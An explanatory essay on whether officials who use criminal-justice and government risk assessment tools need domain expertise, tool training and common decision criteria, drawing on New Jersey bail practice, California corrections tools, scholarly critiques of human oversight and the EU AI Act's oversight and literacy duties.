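# Expertise, training and common decision criteria for officials who use risk assessment tools

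## How a risk score becomes an official decision

A risk tool is a checklist, formula or machine-learning model that estimates how likely a person is to cause or suffer a defined harm. Criminal courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date, parole agencies whether a released prisoner will offend again, and child protection agencies whether a child is in danger at home. The tool gives each person a score, which may be a number or a band (low, moderate or high), and an official then decides what happens to that person.

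Does an official who uses a risk assessment tool need to be an expert in the field, with training on the tool? Should all officials who use the same tool follow common decision criteria, meaning one written set of rules for which action follows from which score and when to depart from it? Both questions are hard to answer in the abstract because several people with different jobs and training act between the raw facts and the final decision. Bail is a good example because American courts publish their forms, their point tables and much of their policy.

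### One bail case in four steps

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and on what conditions. Courts in many places consult the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk tool developed by the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures. Suppose that police in New Jersey arrest a 30-year-old man for theft. He has one earlier conviction, for a misdemeanour, and a charge still open in another state. He missed a court date last year. He has never served a sentence in jail or prison, and nothing in his record is violent.

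An officer of the state's Pretrial Services Program, which is part of the court administration, enters these facts. The bail statute, in Justia's *2022 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2022), requires the officer to finish in time for a judge to decide within 48 hours of the man's arrival in jail. The *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) restricts officers to adult criminal and court records and excludes anything the defendant reports about himself, so the officer needs no interview. The manual comes from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the initiative that supports courts in using the PSA.

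The work is mostly clerical, but it still requires some judgement. If the officer cannot tell from another state's record whether a charge is still open, the manual's rule is to leave it out, though the officer may check with the court that holds the file. A defendant who has pleaded guilty and is awaiting sentence has a conviction in some jurisdictions and a pending charge in others, depending on which event the local courts treat as the end of a case.

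Software then computes the score. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) sets out the calculation, which is simple enough to do by hand. In the score for failure to appear, a pending charge adds 1 point and any prior conviction adds 1. One missed court date in the past two years adds 2 points, two or more add 4, and an older missed date adds 1. The man has 4 points out of a possible 7, which converts to a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6.

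A second list, with seven factors, covers the risk of a new arrest. He gets 3 points for the pending charge, 1 for the misdemeanour and 1 for the missed court date, and those 5 points also convert to a score of 4. A third list determines whether he is flagged for violence, and his total is well below the threshold. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) includes among its core requirements that officers not calculate scores by hand, to avoid human error.

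Weighted checklists of this kind are the norm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on criminal justice tools and concluded that most of those in use appear to rest on older statistical methods. The PSA's points seem to come from a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, with the results rounded to whole numbers. They could identify only one working use of advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The checklists predict moderately well. One review they cite found values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, on a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

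Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Promoting Success* says the PSA "provides a score; it doesn't make recommendations about whether to release or detain". The recommendation, which is the action that a policy attaches to a score, comes from a separate document, New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024). One of its twelve written steps is a decision matrix, a grid with the failure-to-appear score along one side and the new-arrest score along the other. A man who scores 4 on both falls in the box for release with level 2 monitoring, which means one phone call and one meeting with an officer each month.

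The other steps take the charge into account. If the man were also charged with possessing a handgun without a permit, the framework would move him up to level 3, with a call and a meeting every two weeks, even though both his scores would still be 4. If the charges were burglary and a firearm offence, it would recommend no release whatever his scores. Such rules exist because someone with a clean record who is charged with serious violence gets very low PSA scores, as Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* points out. A grid based on the scores alone would release that person with few or no conditions.

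The rules for turning a risk score into a decision are policy, and they can change even if the prediction stays the same. In June 2022, New Jersey's governor signed a law on gun offences. Five weeks later, Grant (2022) issued a revised framework in *Criminal Justice Reform*, a directive to the state's judges and court managers.

The judge decides last. According to a New Jersey Courts brochure, only a judge can release a defendant or set conditions, and a judge can order detention only if the prosecutor asks for it. A judge may reject the recommendation but must explain why in the release order, under a provision in Justia's *2021 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2021).

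The recommendation still carries legal weight. In a 2018 case published by New Jersey Courts, the state's Supreme Court considered a rule allowing judges to treat a recommendation against release as sufficient evidence to overcome the presumption that defendants go free before trial. The court maintained that recommendations "do not replace judicial discretion".

The case therefore contains a prediction (two 4s and no flag), a recommendation (monitoring at level 2) and a decision (the judge's order). New Jersey Courts distinguish the first two by describing the PSA as a tool for measuring risk and the framework as a tool for managing it. The *PSA Scoring App*, software for courts that use the PSA, computes the scores, applies the local matrix and prepares the report. A judge who reads that report could easily mistake the recommendation, which a committee wrote, for a statistical finding.

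### Expertise, training and the power to depart

The person who completes the tool is usually not the person who makes the decision. In New Orleans, according to Orleans Parish Criminal District Court's *Public Safety Assessment Bench Card* (2024), intake specialists complete the PSA before the defendant's first appearance. Judges then base their decisions on the circumstances of the case, their "extensive knowledge of the law" and their discretion. A judge may therefore decide on release without ever having scored a defendant, and the intake specialist, who may know exactly how the tool counts a missed hearing, has no say in that decision.

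Rules and debates about "human oversight" tend not to distinguish between domain expertise, tool training and the authority to depart from a score. Domain expertise is knowledge and experience of the relevant field, such as bail law or child protection. Tool training teaches officials how to fill in a particular tool, what its score means and where it fails. The authority to depart from the score is a legal power, which an official can hold without having the expertise or the training. A rule that a qualified judge must make the final decision guarantees authority and probably domain expertise, but it doesn't ensure that the judge knows what the score leaves out.

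In a 2017 New Jersey case, appellate judges noted in an opinion published by New Jersey Courts that the trial court appeared to have given weight to a defendant's low scores for failure to appear and new criminal activity. Neither score took into account that the defendant had spent several years in a juvenile facility. A person in custody has little opportunity to miss court dates or be arrested as an adult, so a short record means less than it would for someone who had been at liberty. The trial court also didn't give the written explanation that the law requires when it rejected Pretrial Services' recommendation of detention. The trial judge had legal expertise and full authority, but seems not to have known, or not to have used, the fact that the scores left out the time in custody. A single case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that officials with legal training still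 need training on the tool.

### Two points at which officials differ

Officials can diverge at the end of the process or at the start, when they may score the same person differently. In the earlier example of the man with an open charge in another state, a second officer might find the record unclear, not call the other court and, as the manual directs, leave the charge out. The man's failure-to-appear score would stay at 4, because 3 and 4 points convert to the same score, but his new-arrest score would fall from 4 to 2. The matrix would then recommend monitoring at level 1, which is a monthly phone call with no meetings. The recommendation would change even though neither officer broke a rule and the man's conduct was the same.

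At the final step, officials may treat the same score differently. For example, two judges might accept the same defendants' risk scores and care only about whether people come to court. One releases everyone whose risk of failing to appear is below 30%, while the other sets the limit at 40%.

| Risk of failing to appear | Defendants | Expected failures if released | Judge with a 30% limit | Judge with a 40% limit |
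|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 4 | releases | releases |
| 20% | 30 | 6 | releases | releases |
| 35% | 20 | 7 | detains | releases |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | detains | detains |

The stricter judge releases 70 people and can expect 10 of them to miss court, while the more lenient judge releases 90 and can expect 17 to miss court. Whether the 20 people in the 35% group are released depends only on which judge hears their cases.

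Both judges have read the scores correctly, but they disagree about how many people it is worth jailing to prevent a missed appearance. The stricter judge jails 20 people to prevent 7 missed appearances, and 13 of those 20 would have turned up anyway. Whether that is worth doing depends on how bad a missed hearing is compared with some weeks in jail for a person whom no court has convicted. A judge may learn more about both harms from experience, and training will teach him what 35% means, but neither determines how to weigh one harm against the other. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi likewise argue that where to set any threshold is a normative choice that data cannot settle. The case for common decision criteria therefore does not depend on officials being ignorant, since even two perfectly trained experts could disagree about whether to jail 20 people in every hundred.

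Real judges vary this much or more. Brookings' *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice* describes research by Jung and colleagues, who found that judges in one undisclosed jurisdiction released anywhere from roughly 50% to almost 90% of defendants. Raw release rates depend on both a judge's threshold and the kind of cases the judge hears, so the range alone doesn't show how much of the gap came from the judges.

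If both judges adopt the 30% limit, the gap of 20 people disappears, but differences in data entry remain. Suppose one intake officer tracks down unclear out-of-state charges, which moves five people from the 20% group to the 35% group, and another officer does not. Those five stay in jail under the first officer and go home under the second. The shared limit may even make the second officer's omission matter more, because the outcome now depends on whether the score is above or below the limit.

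Officials can still make overrides, which are decisions that depart from the score or from the recommendation attached to it. If one judge overrides the limit to detain 10 of the 70 low-scoring defendants and the other never does, their detention totals again differ by 10. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research advises courts to keep exceptions few, since otherwise "exceptions may overshadow the rule". In the same guide, it also expects judges to weigh what prosecutors, defence lawyers and victims tell them, and the defendant's job, family and housing. Overrides can let judges apply their domain expertise, but they can also make decisions inconsistent again. Much of the dispute over common criteria is about which effect is larger.

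A shared threshold also doesn't correct an error that all the judges share. If 30% is too strict, every judge is now too strict in the same way. The rule reduces noise (the unwanted scatter between judgements of the same case) but not bias (the average error in one direction).

### Risk scoring in California's prisons and parole offices

Government agencies still use such tools. In June 2026, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) listed six systems then in use that assist or replace officials' discretion in decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The department had surveyed 182 state agencies. Three of the six belong to the state's corrections department.

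The previous edition, the California Department of Technology's *AB 302 High-Risk Automated Decision Systems Report* (2025), recorded 197 responses and no high-risk systems. According to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026), the technology department attributed the increase to six to closer questioning of agencies, and the corrections department had used one of the six, COMPAS, for at least a decade. Each agency still judges for itself whether its systems meet the definition, so six is best read as a minimum.

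Staff must do quite different things to use the three corrections tools. The California Static Risk Assessment uses age, gender and criminal record to calculate a score from 1 to 5. The corrections department trains most users only to find the score and a smaller group to calculate it by hand. The department cannot change an automated score, and a prisoner who disputes one must appeal to the county that reported the criminal record. A score of 5 puts the prisoner under "High Control" supervision on parole and, under the policy as the department describes it, automatically bars him from the state's community reentry programmes.

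The department uses COMPAS mainly to choose rehabilitation programmes. The tool relies on a 74-question interview, and the way staff ask the questions can skew the answers. The department therefore trains staff to conduct the interview consistently and says it continuously tests whether different staff members reach the same result for the same person. The inventory includes no figures from these tests. A counsellor can override a score that they think misrepresents someone, for example because it reflects a very old crime.

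The third tool, used for parole violations, combines the static risk score with the severity of the violation and recommends one of five levels of response. A parole agent may choose another level but must name the "stabilizing" or "destabilizing" factors that justify it, and supervisors can override the agent's choice. Agents learn at their basic academy that the output is only a recommendation, and managers track departures from it in a regular report. An agent who believes that a parolee's static score is wrong cannot correct it but can choose a different level of response.

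## The arguments for expertise, training and common criteria

### Broken legs and other missing facts

The main argument for domain expertise is that an expert may know a decisive fact that the tool omits. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard illustration in 1954. Suppose a formula predicts, on good evidence, that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, so anyone who knows about this one should disregard the prediction.

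A bail defendant who has never missed a court date will usually get a low failure-to-appear score on the PSA. The score stays low even if police arrested him at an airport with a one-way ticket and his savings in cash, because the PSA draws only on court and criminal records. A judge who ignored the ticket would be making an obvious mistake, but other facts take more experience to interpret. A judge who has sat in one city for years may know that two of its courts often summon the same person for the same morning, and may therefore give less weight to two missed hearings than a newcomer would.

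The legal scholar Oswald (2018), in *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector*, accepts that statistical methods beat human judgement when both have identical data. She says the responsible official must check whether the data are identical. The official must also check whether the developers built the tool for this kind of decision, and whether the people in its training data resemble the person being assessed, because a model built from the records of adult men may be of little use for a teenage girl.

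Experts may also be better at weighing aims other than reducing risk. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) distinguish estimating a risk from deciding what to do about it. A bail judge has to protect the defendant's liberty as well as limit missed hearings and new crimes. An official who grants government home loans has to help people on low incomes as well as limit defaults, so even a perfect prediction of default would not settle whether to grant a loan.

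One objection is that experts tend to find exceptions too readily, a worry shared by Meehl, who favoured formulas for most purposes. His broken-leg example is persuasive because the injury is easy to verify, almost certainly keeps the man at home and is missing from the formula. A defendant's manner in court is also missing from the formula, but it may have nothing to do with whether he returns to court. Grove and Meehl, whom Oswald quotes, called it unethical to use the less accurate of two methods of prediction.

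The best-known evidence that judges respond to irrelevant facts is a study in which favourable rulings peaked after meal breaks. Oswald notes that critics have explained the pattern by the order in which cases came up, or by judges sensibly managing their time. Green and Chen cite findings that are harder to dismiss, including research in which judges showed much the same cognitive and racial biases as lay people, and a study in which experts used algorithmic forecasts less effectively than lay people did.

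A defender of expertise could reply that these findings justify limiting departures from the score, but not banning them. An agency could require the official to name a fact that someone else can check, explain why it bears on the predicted outcome and confirm that the tool leaves it out. Under that rule, an official could depart from the score because of the airport ticket, but not because of the defendant's manner. Evidence that officials predict poorly also does little to show that they weigh liberty badly, though that doesn't mean each official should weigh it alone.

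### Knowing what a score means

One argument for training officials on a tool is that it often doesn't predict what its name suggests. Yeung and Harkens (2023), in *How do ‘technical’ design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools*, examine the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), a machine-learning model that custody officers in Durham, England, formerly used to help decide whether to offer an arrested person a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. The developers described the score as a forecast of whether the person would commit an offence within two years. But they built the tool from arrest data, and many arrests don't end in a conviction, while many crimes lead to no arrest. Yeung and Harkens argue that the accurate label would be "re-arrest" predictor.

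An untrained officer could easily misread such a score. He might think "high risk" means that the person is violent, when it means that the person resembles others whom police later arrested for violence. He might also use a two-year forecast to judge what a defendant will do in the four months before trial, which would overstate the danger.

Some tools also merge different outcomes. Partnership on AI's *Requirement 3* criticises pretrial tools that give one score for the chance that a defendant will either miss court or face a new arrest. The two outcomes have different causes and remedies. A parent without childcare is more likely to miss a hearing but not much more likely to commit a crime, and a text message or a lift to the courthouse can prevent a missed hearing but not a new arrest. A judge who doesn't know that the score combines the two may jail someone who only needed a reminder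 to come to court.

Courts have tried to inform judges about error. In *Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the state's Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool, but only with written warnings. These had to state that the maker kept the weighting of factors secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies suggested it disproportionately classified minority offenders as higher risk, and that it needed regular re-checking as populations changed. Partnership on AI considers the warnings a useful start but not enough. Judges may stop noticing a warning that appears at the top of every report, and the warnings don't explain how to take them into account when reading a score.

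A deeper difficulty is that teaching officials a tool's error rate does little to help them identify which predictions are wrong. Suppose that a tool correctly predicts whether 80 of 100 defendants will come to court, and that a judge has learned this figure in training. If she reverses ten predictions at random, she can expect to correct two errors and introduce eight new ones, so accuracy would fall from 80% to 74%. To break even, half of the predictions she reverses must be wrong, which is two and a half times the tool's overall error rate.

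More technical detail may not help either. HART had over 4.2 million decision points, according to Oswald, and no custody officer could trace a score through them. It would be more useful for training to cover the circumstances in which a tool fails. Oswald borrows the example of a police system that forecasts crime from recent incidents. The system may exaggerate the danger in an area just after a carnival, but an officer who knows what goes into the forecast can allow for that. The same kind of knowledge would have helped in the New Jersey case about years spent in juvenile custody.

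Officials in different roles need different training. Oswald argues that how much explanation an official needs depends on how fast they must act and how much is at stake. A police officer responding to a domestic violence call may not need a discussion of borderline scores, but her managers do because they monitor the tool. Parole board members should know much more, because they have time and their mistakes can seriously harm both prisoners and victims.

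### What common criteria add

The simplest argument for common decision criteria is that the state should treat people in the same position the same way. If one judge applies a limit of 30% and another applies 40%, a defendant who scores 35% will be treated differently depending on which judge he gets, and he has no say in that.

Shared written rules also let people foresee decisions. A defence lawyer who knows the rules can tell her client what to expect and concentrate on the facts that might change the outcome. The rules make auditing possible as well. If each official has a private threshold, a reviewer can't tell whether an official who detained a low-scoring defendant was making an exception. With a shared rule, the reviewer can count overrides, read the reasons for them and check whether officials depart from the rule more often for defendants of one race.

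The instruction to "treat like cases alike" does not specify what makes cases alike. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, follow the legal scholar Peter Westen in arguing that people are alike only with respect to some purpose. A tall man and a short woman may be equals when a factory is hiring but not when a basketball coach is. Two defendants may be alike in their risk of missing court but quite different in their risk of violence. Common criteria therefore have to state the purpose of the decision before anyone can tell whether officials are applying them consistently.

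Creel and Hellman add that if someone follows an algorithm in some cases and ignores it in others, the real decision procedure is the algorithm and the person together. An agency can't claim consistency just because its software gives identical answers to identical inputs; it has to look at what officials did with those answers.

One objection is that a rule may miss what is particular to a case, such as the plane ticket. A written exception can deal with some of this, but it makes decisions less consistent. The other objection is that a shared rule may be wrong, in which case every official who follows it will make the same mistake.

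### When consistency makes things worse

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in their book *Noise* (2021), use a standard statistical formula to show how inconsistency and shared error combine:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The mean squared error is the average of the squared distances between each judgement and the true value. Noise is the standard deviation of the judgements, which measures how widely they scatter.

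Suppose a person's true risk is 30% and five officials estimate it at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50%. Their estimates average 30%, so the bias is 0. The squared errors are 400, 100, 0, 100 and 400, which average 200. The agency could instead require all five officials to use one figure.

| Approach | Bias squared | Noise squared | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five officials judge for themselves | 0 | 200 | 200 |
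| Common rule of 40% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Common rule of 50% | 400 | 0 | 400 |

A shared rule of 40% is wrong every time but still halves the mean squared error, while a rule of 50% doubles it. Any shared figure that is off by less than about 14 points (the square root of 200), so between roughly 16 and 44%, is more accurate overall than the five officials' separate estimates. Consistency therefore helps only if the shared rule is accurate enough, though it doesn't have to be perfect.

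The same arithmetic applies to broken-leg cases, where the record omits a relevant fact. Suppose that two people have the same recorded facts, so a common rule puts both at 45%, but one has a true risk of 25% and the other 65%. The rule is wrong by 20 percentage points for each, so its mean squared error is 400. If officials can tell the two people apart and their estimates scatter around each true value as widely as before, their error is 200 and the agency should let them judge. If they can't tell them apart and their estimates scatter around 45% for both, their noise adds to the rule's error, for a total of 600. Much of the dispute between rules and judgement is therefore about a factual question, whether officials can tell such people apart.

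The formula has limits. Nobody observes a person's true risk, only whether he came to court. Squaring also treats an overestimate of 20 points as being as bad as an underestimate of 20, but a society that would rather release a dangerous man than jail a harmless one would consider the overestimate worse. The formula can guide prediction, but the decision to release or detain someone needs a separate argument.

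### Mistakes that follow a person around

Creel and Hellman argue that a single arbitrary decision by an employer or lender usually wrongs nobody. If one employer hires only people who like puns, a rejected applicant can apply elsewhere. But if a thousand employers use the same screening software, an applicant it wrongly screens out is rejected by all of them, and Creel and Hellman argue that this exclusion wrongs the applicant.

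As a remedy, they propose deliberately varying which model is used. Suppose that ten of 1,000 applicants are well qualified. One model might find all of them except Juan, and another all except Alice. The two models are equally accurate, so an employer who picks one at random for each decision loses no accuracy, and neither Alice nor Juan is rejected everywhere. On this view, some inconsistency between decision-makers protects people against error.

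This may not carry over well to courts. A job applicant can apply to many employers, but a defendant usually goes before one judge and isn't helped if another judge is more lenient. Creel and Hellman also treat criminal justice as a special case, because so much is at stake for the person that officials have a duty to be accurate. Few people would accept choosing at random between two models to decide who goes to jail.

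The argument that common criteria spread mistakes is stronger when officials reuse one score in several decisions about the same person. A single error in California's static risk score can count against a prisoner in several later decisions, and common criteria would ensure that it does. Defenders of common criteria answer that a shared mistake is at least easier to correct. New Jersey could revise its bail framework for the whole state at once, which would be impossible if every judge kept a private set of rules.

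### The rule against fettering discretion

In some legal systems, an agency acts unlawfully if it imposes common criteria too rigidly, because officials must use the discretion that the legislature gives them. CLIC's *Fetter of discretion*, a Hong Kong legal guide, explains that a blanket policy is objectionable because it fixes the outcome before anyone has looked at the facts of the case.

The Court of Appeal's decision in *Hippolyte, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State* (2025) is a recent English example. Jeanell Hippolyte applied to stay in the United Kingdom under the Windrush Scheme, set up by the government for long-settled migrants from the Commonwealth and their families. The Home Office refused her because she had not lived in the country continuously for the required period. Ministers had a statutory power to waive that condition, but nobody had considered using it.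 The High Court found this failure unlawful but left the refusal in place because it judged that she would very probably have lost anyway.

The appeal judges disagreed about the remedy. *Discretion restated* (2026), by the law firm Capsticks, explains that a court that predicts how an official would have used her discretion is starting to do the official's job, and that courts normally quash the decision and send it back. The judges accepted that Hippolyte might well lose again. They also accepted that an agency may have a policy, as long as its officials remain willing to listen to anything an applicant wants to say.

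No risk tool was involved, but the consequences for decision matrices are fairly clear. An English agency could adopt a matrix and expect officials to follow it in most cases, but it could not rule out exceptions or refuse to hear about the plane ticket. Capsticks draws the same lesson for automation and warns against a "computer says no" approach. It is less certain how judges would apply the principle to a real tool. Local Government Lawyer reports that the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, has pointed out that public law developed to hold human officials to account, not automated systems.

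The rule limits agencies much more than legislatures. Parliament can remove a discretion that it created, and an official who then applies the statute mechanically does nothing wrong. The rule also does little for critics of common criteria if officials comply only in form, since an official may consider every applicant's case and still follow the matrix every time.

### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

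The arguments so far assume that a suitable official with the right training and rules can supervise a tool. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) challenges that assumption. Green reviewed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

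He argues that none of these gives much protection. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp the output. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and most of the research he reviews finds that they follow bad advice and reject good advice. Policies that require meaningful oversight depend on officials understanding the algorithm and weighing its output against everything else. But explanations can make people trust wrong answers more, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

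Green thinks the job itself is badly designed. Agencies adopt a tool because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its errors, even though judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one. He also finds the aim contradictory, because agencies want consistency from algorithms and flexibility from officials but seldom say which should take priority. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court praised risk scores for improving sentencing, yet upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that if a score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to show it to the judge.

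His other complaint is that a rule putting a human in charge lets leaders buy a poor tool and blame the frontline worker who uses it. After police in Detroit arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, faulted sloppy detective work.

Green would make the agency justify the tool before using it, and he would ban some uses outright. For other uses, the right division of labour depends on how much individual discretion the decision needs and how far testing has shown the algorithm to be reliable, given the stakes.

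| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Officials decide, with the tool only where research shows a benefit | Officials decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides most or all cases | Officials decide, with the tool only where research shows a benefit |

Green would require an agency that plans to have people and algorithms work together to test the combination, first in the laboratory with lay people and then with practitioners. The agency would also have to publish the results, win approval from the public or an elected body, and keep monitoring afterwards, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. Until an agency has such evidence, Green would presume that its human oversight doesn't work.

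One of several objections to this comes from Green himself, who calls it an open question how far better design could improve oversight. He mentions having officials record a preliminary view before they see the score, and he cites an evaluation in which child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors. If some officials can correct a tool's errors, effective oversight is possible, and the conditions that allow it deserve study.

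His evidence about judges also depends on what counts as a mistake. He treats it as harmful that judges so often detain people whom the recommendation would release. But a judge who overrides a recommendation may be predicting badly, or may be less willing than the committee that wrote it to risk a missed hearing, and a count of overrides doesn't show which. Differences in willingness to take that risk do less to explain why, as he reports, judges often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

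Lawyers also answer that catching errors is only part of an official's job. Oswald, and Yeung and Harkens, argue that a person facing a serious decision has a claim to know the reasons for it and to argue back. Someone has to listen to the argument and be able to change the result. This holds even if officials predict no better than the tool.

Green could accept most of that. He doesn't propose to remove officials from high-stakes decisions, and in his table the judge still decides bail. He rejects the inference that a tool is safe to use because a judge makes the decision, and none of these replies justifies it. They do suggest that his burden of proof is uneven, because an agency that can't yet show that its tool helps must go on with human judgement, which nobody has required to pass a similar test. Green responds that an agency that turns down a tool is free to pursue other reforms.

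### Who sets the threshold

A threshold implies a weight for each kind of error. Let M be the harm of a missed hearing and D the harm of jailing someone who would have come to court. If the risk of a missed hearing is p, releasing the person has an expected harm of p × M and detaining them has an expected harm of (1 − p) × D. The two are equal at the threshold, p = D ÷ (D + M). This ignores the harm of jailing people who would have missed court, and including it would raise the threshold.

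A judge with a 30% limit is therefore acting as if a missed hearing were about 2.3 times as bad as a needless detention. For a judge with a 40% limit, the ratio is 1.5. Anyone who thinks a needless detention is worse than a missed hearing must set the limit above 50%. By that standard, both judges in the earlier example are too strict and should release all 100 defendants, since none has a risk above 50%.

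Yeung and Harkens think the law already supports this. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people go free because convicting the innocent is worse. Yeung and Harkens argue that risk tools used against people who are still legally innocent must likewise be designed so that they are more likely to label a dangerous person harmless than a harmless person dangerous. HART's developers deliberately did the opposite. They were open about this, but Yeung and Harkens could find no comparable information for the other two tools they studied.

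The legal claim is open to dispute. The presumption of innocence concerns whether someone committed a past crime, and English bail law expressly allows detention to prevent a future one. HART's score also affected access to a rehabilitation programme, not detention. Only people with a moderate score could enter, and Yeung and Harkens complain that the chosen balance of errors didn't fit the programme's purpose. But their point about authority still holds, because a police force and its academic partners decided how to trade one person's interests against another's as a step in building software.

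Individual officials know the case best, but they have little claim to set the general threshold. One judge may detain defendants at a 30% risk and another at 40%, though neither was chosen for her views on the value of liberty. An official's threshold may also drift without her noticing. In an experiment with lay participants, Green and Chen found that seeing a risk score changed how heavily people weighed risk in their decisions. If judges react the same way, a tool can alter bail policy without a vote or public debate.

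Legislatures have the strongest claim to decide how much liberty to trade for how much safety, and they decide in public. Yeung and Harkens want agencies to have express statutory authority before adopting a tool that extends the state's power in new ways. But legislatures are poorly placed to set a cutoff score, because statutes are slow to amend and the meaning of a score of 4 can change whenever developers revise the tool or the population shifts.

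Agencies can keep up with such changes, but they work mostly out of public view and may prefer whatever threshold helps them avoid a scandal. Green's proposals would help by requiring an agency to publish its reasoning and take comments before it sets the rule. Yeung and Harkens would add a public register of how developers balanced the errors and who made the choice.

The most defensible arrangement is for the legislature to state the purpose and which error is worse, the agency to turn that into a published threshold, and the official to depart from the threshold in unusual cases, with written reasons. New Jersey comes fairly close. Its statute creates a presumption of release, the court administration provides a matrix, and judges must explain any departure. But the statute does not specify how many needless detentions are acceptable to prevent one missed hearing, so the people who drew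 up the matrix had to decide that themselves.

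## What current rules require of officials

The general rules on government AI in the European Union, Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom do not require officials who use the same risk tool to apply the same decision criteria. Most call for some competence or training, but they leave each agency to decide how much, and they rarely make clear whether an official must know the field, the tool or both. Where common criteria exist, they come from narrower law and policy, such as New Jersey's bail framework or Kentucky's statute on pretrial release.

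### Competence, training and authority in the EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act applies its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. These include tools that help police assess whether someone will offend or become a victim of crime, and systems that help judges interpret facts and law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026. It postpones the high-risk duties and weakens a general duty to train staff, but does not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, the two main articles on human oversight.

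Article 26 applies to the "deployer" of an AI system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines a deployer as a person or body, including a public authority, that uses an AI system under its own authority. The police force or court service is therefore responsible for compliance. An officer who misreads a score has not broken the Act, but the force may have if it put an untrained officer in charge of the tool.

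The central provision is Article 26(2), which requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support (European Commission, *Article 26*). It usefully separates qualities that other rules tend to merge. Support presumably includes enough time to look at the case.

The article doesn't define "competence" or set any training hours, syllabus, test or renewal period. A police force could argue that a custody sergeant with 20 years' experience is competent, or even a data analyst who has never worked in a custody suite. Because the article requires "necessary" competence, the standard depends on the task. A serious decision about someone's liberty probably requires knowledge of both the field and the tool.

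Article 14 comes closer to setting out what officials need to learn, although it governs how developers design their systems. A high-risk system must allow the people overseeing it to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly and disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation. It must also help them stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to follow a computed output even when other information shows that it is wrong. Because nearly all of these requirements apply to the tool, a system could meet them all even if the official using it had learned none of this.

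The developer can also use its manual to raise training standards, because Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow the instructions for use. If the manual allows only trained assessors to interpret a score, an agency that lets untrained staff do so is in breach. But a company that wants to sell its tool widely has a reason to require little training.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a police watchlist. Blue Note Logic's *Deployers's obligations*, a summary for organisations that use AI, says that at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. National law can relax this rule for police and border agencies. The Act has no similar rule for risk scores, although two officers who scored the same suspect separately might discover a disagreement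 that one officer working alone could not.

### A weaker literacy duty and later dates

Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025 and covers all AI systems, so it is the only one of the three articles that binds agencies now. It originally required organisations to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Under the Omnibus, they need only "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", suited to their staff's existing knowledge, the setting and the people they will use the system on. Under a newly added sentence, they don't have to guarantee any specific level for any individual. A probation service that offers a suitable online course has probably complied, even if an officer who completes it still can't explain what a score means.

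The law's preamble justifies the change mainly by the burden on businesses, particularly smaller ones. That reasoning applies better to a small business using a chatbot than to a prison service using a risk tool, but the new wording covers both. The Commission must publish practical examples of compliance, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board must recommend common objectives. These may eventually make the duty more specific, but they won't guarantee that any particular official understands the tool.

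The duties in Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the Act's listed high-risk uses, which include policing and the courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The deadline is later for older tools. If a parole board adopts a high-risk tool in mid-2027 and the developer never significantly changes its design, the board has until 2 August 2030 to comply. A second board that buys the same unchanged model in 2029 appears to get the same deadline, because the European Union goes by the date the first unit of a model reached the market. A third board using a tool launched in January 2028 must assign competent overseers from the start. Officials doing the same job could therefore work under different legal standards for more than two years.

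National market surveillance authorities will check compliance, and bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask them for an agency's documentation. An inspector can easily check whether an agency has named an overseer and kept a training record, but it is harder to judge whether the training was enough because the law sets no standard for it. The Omnibus may help because it requires the Commission to explain Article 26 in its guidelines, with particular attention to the needs of local public authorities. It sets no deadline for that part of the guidelines.

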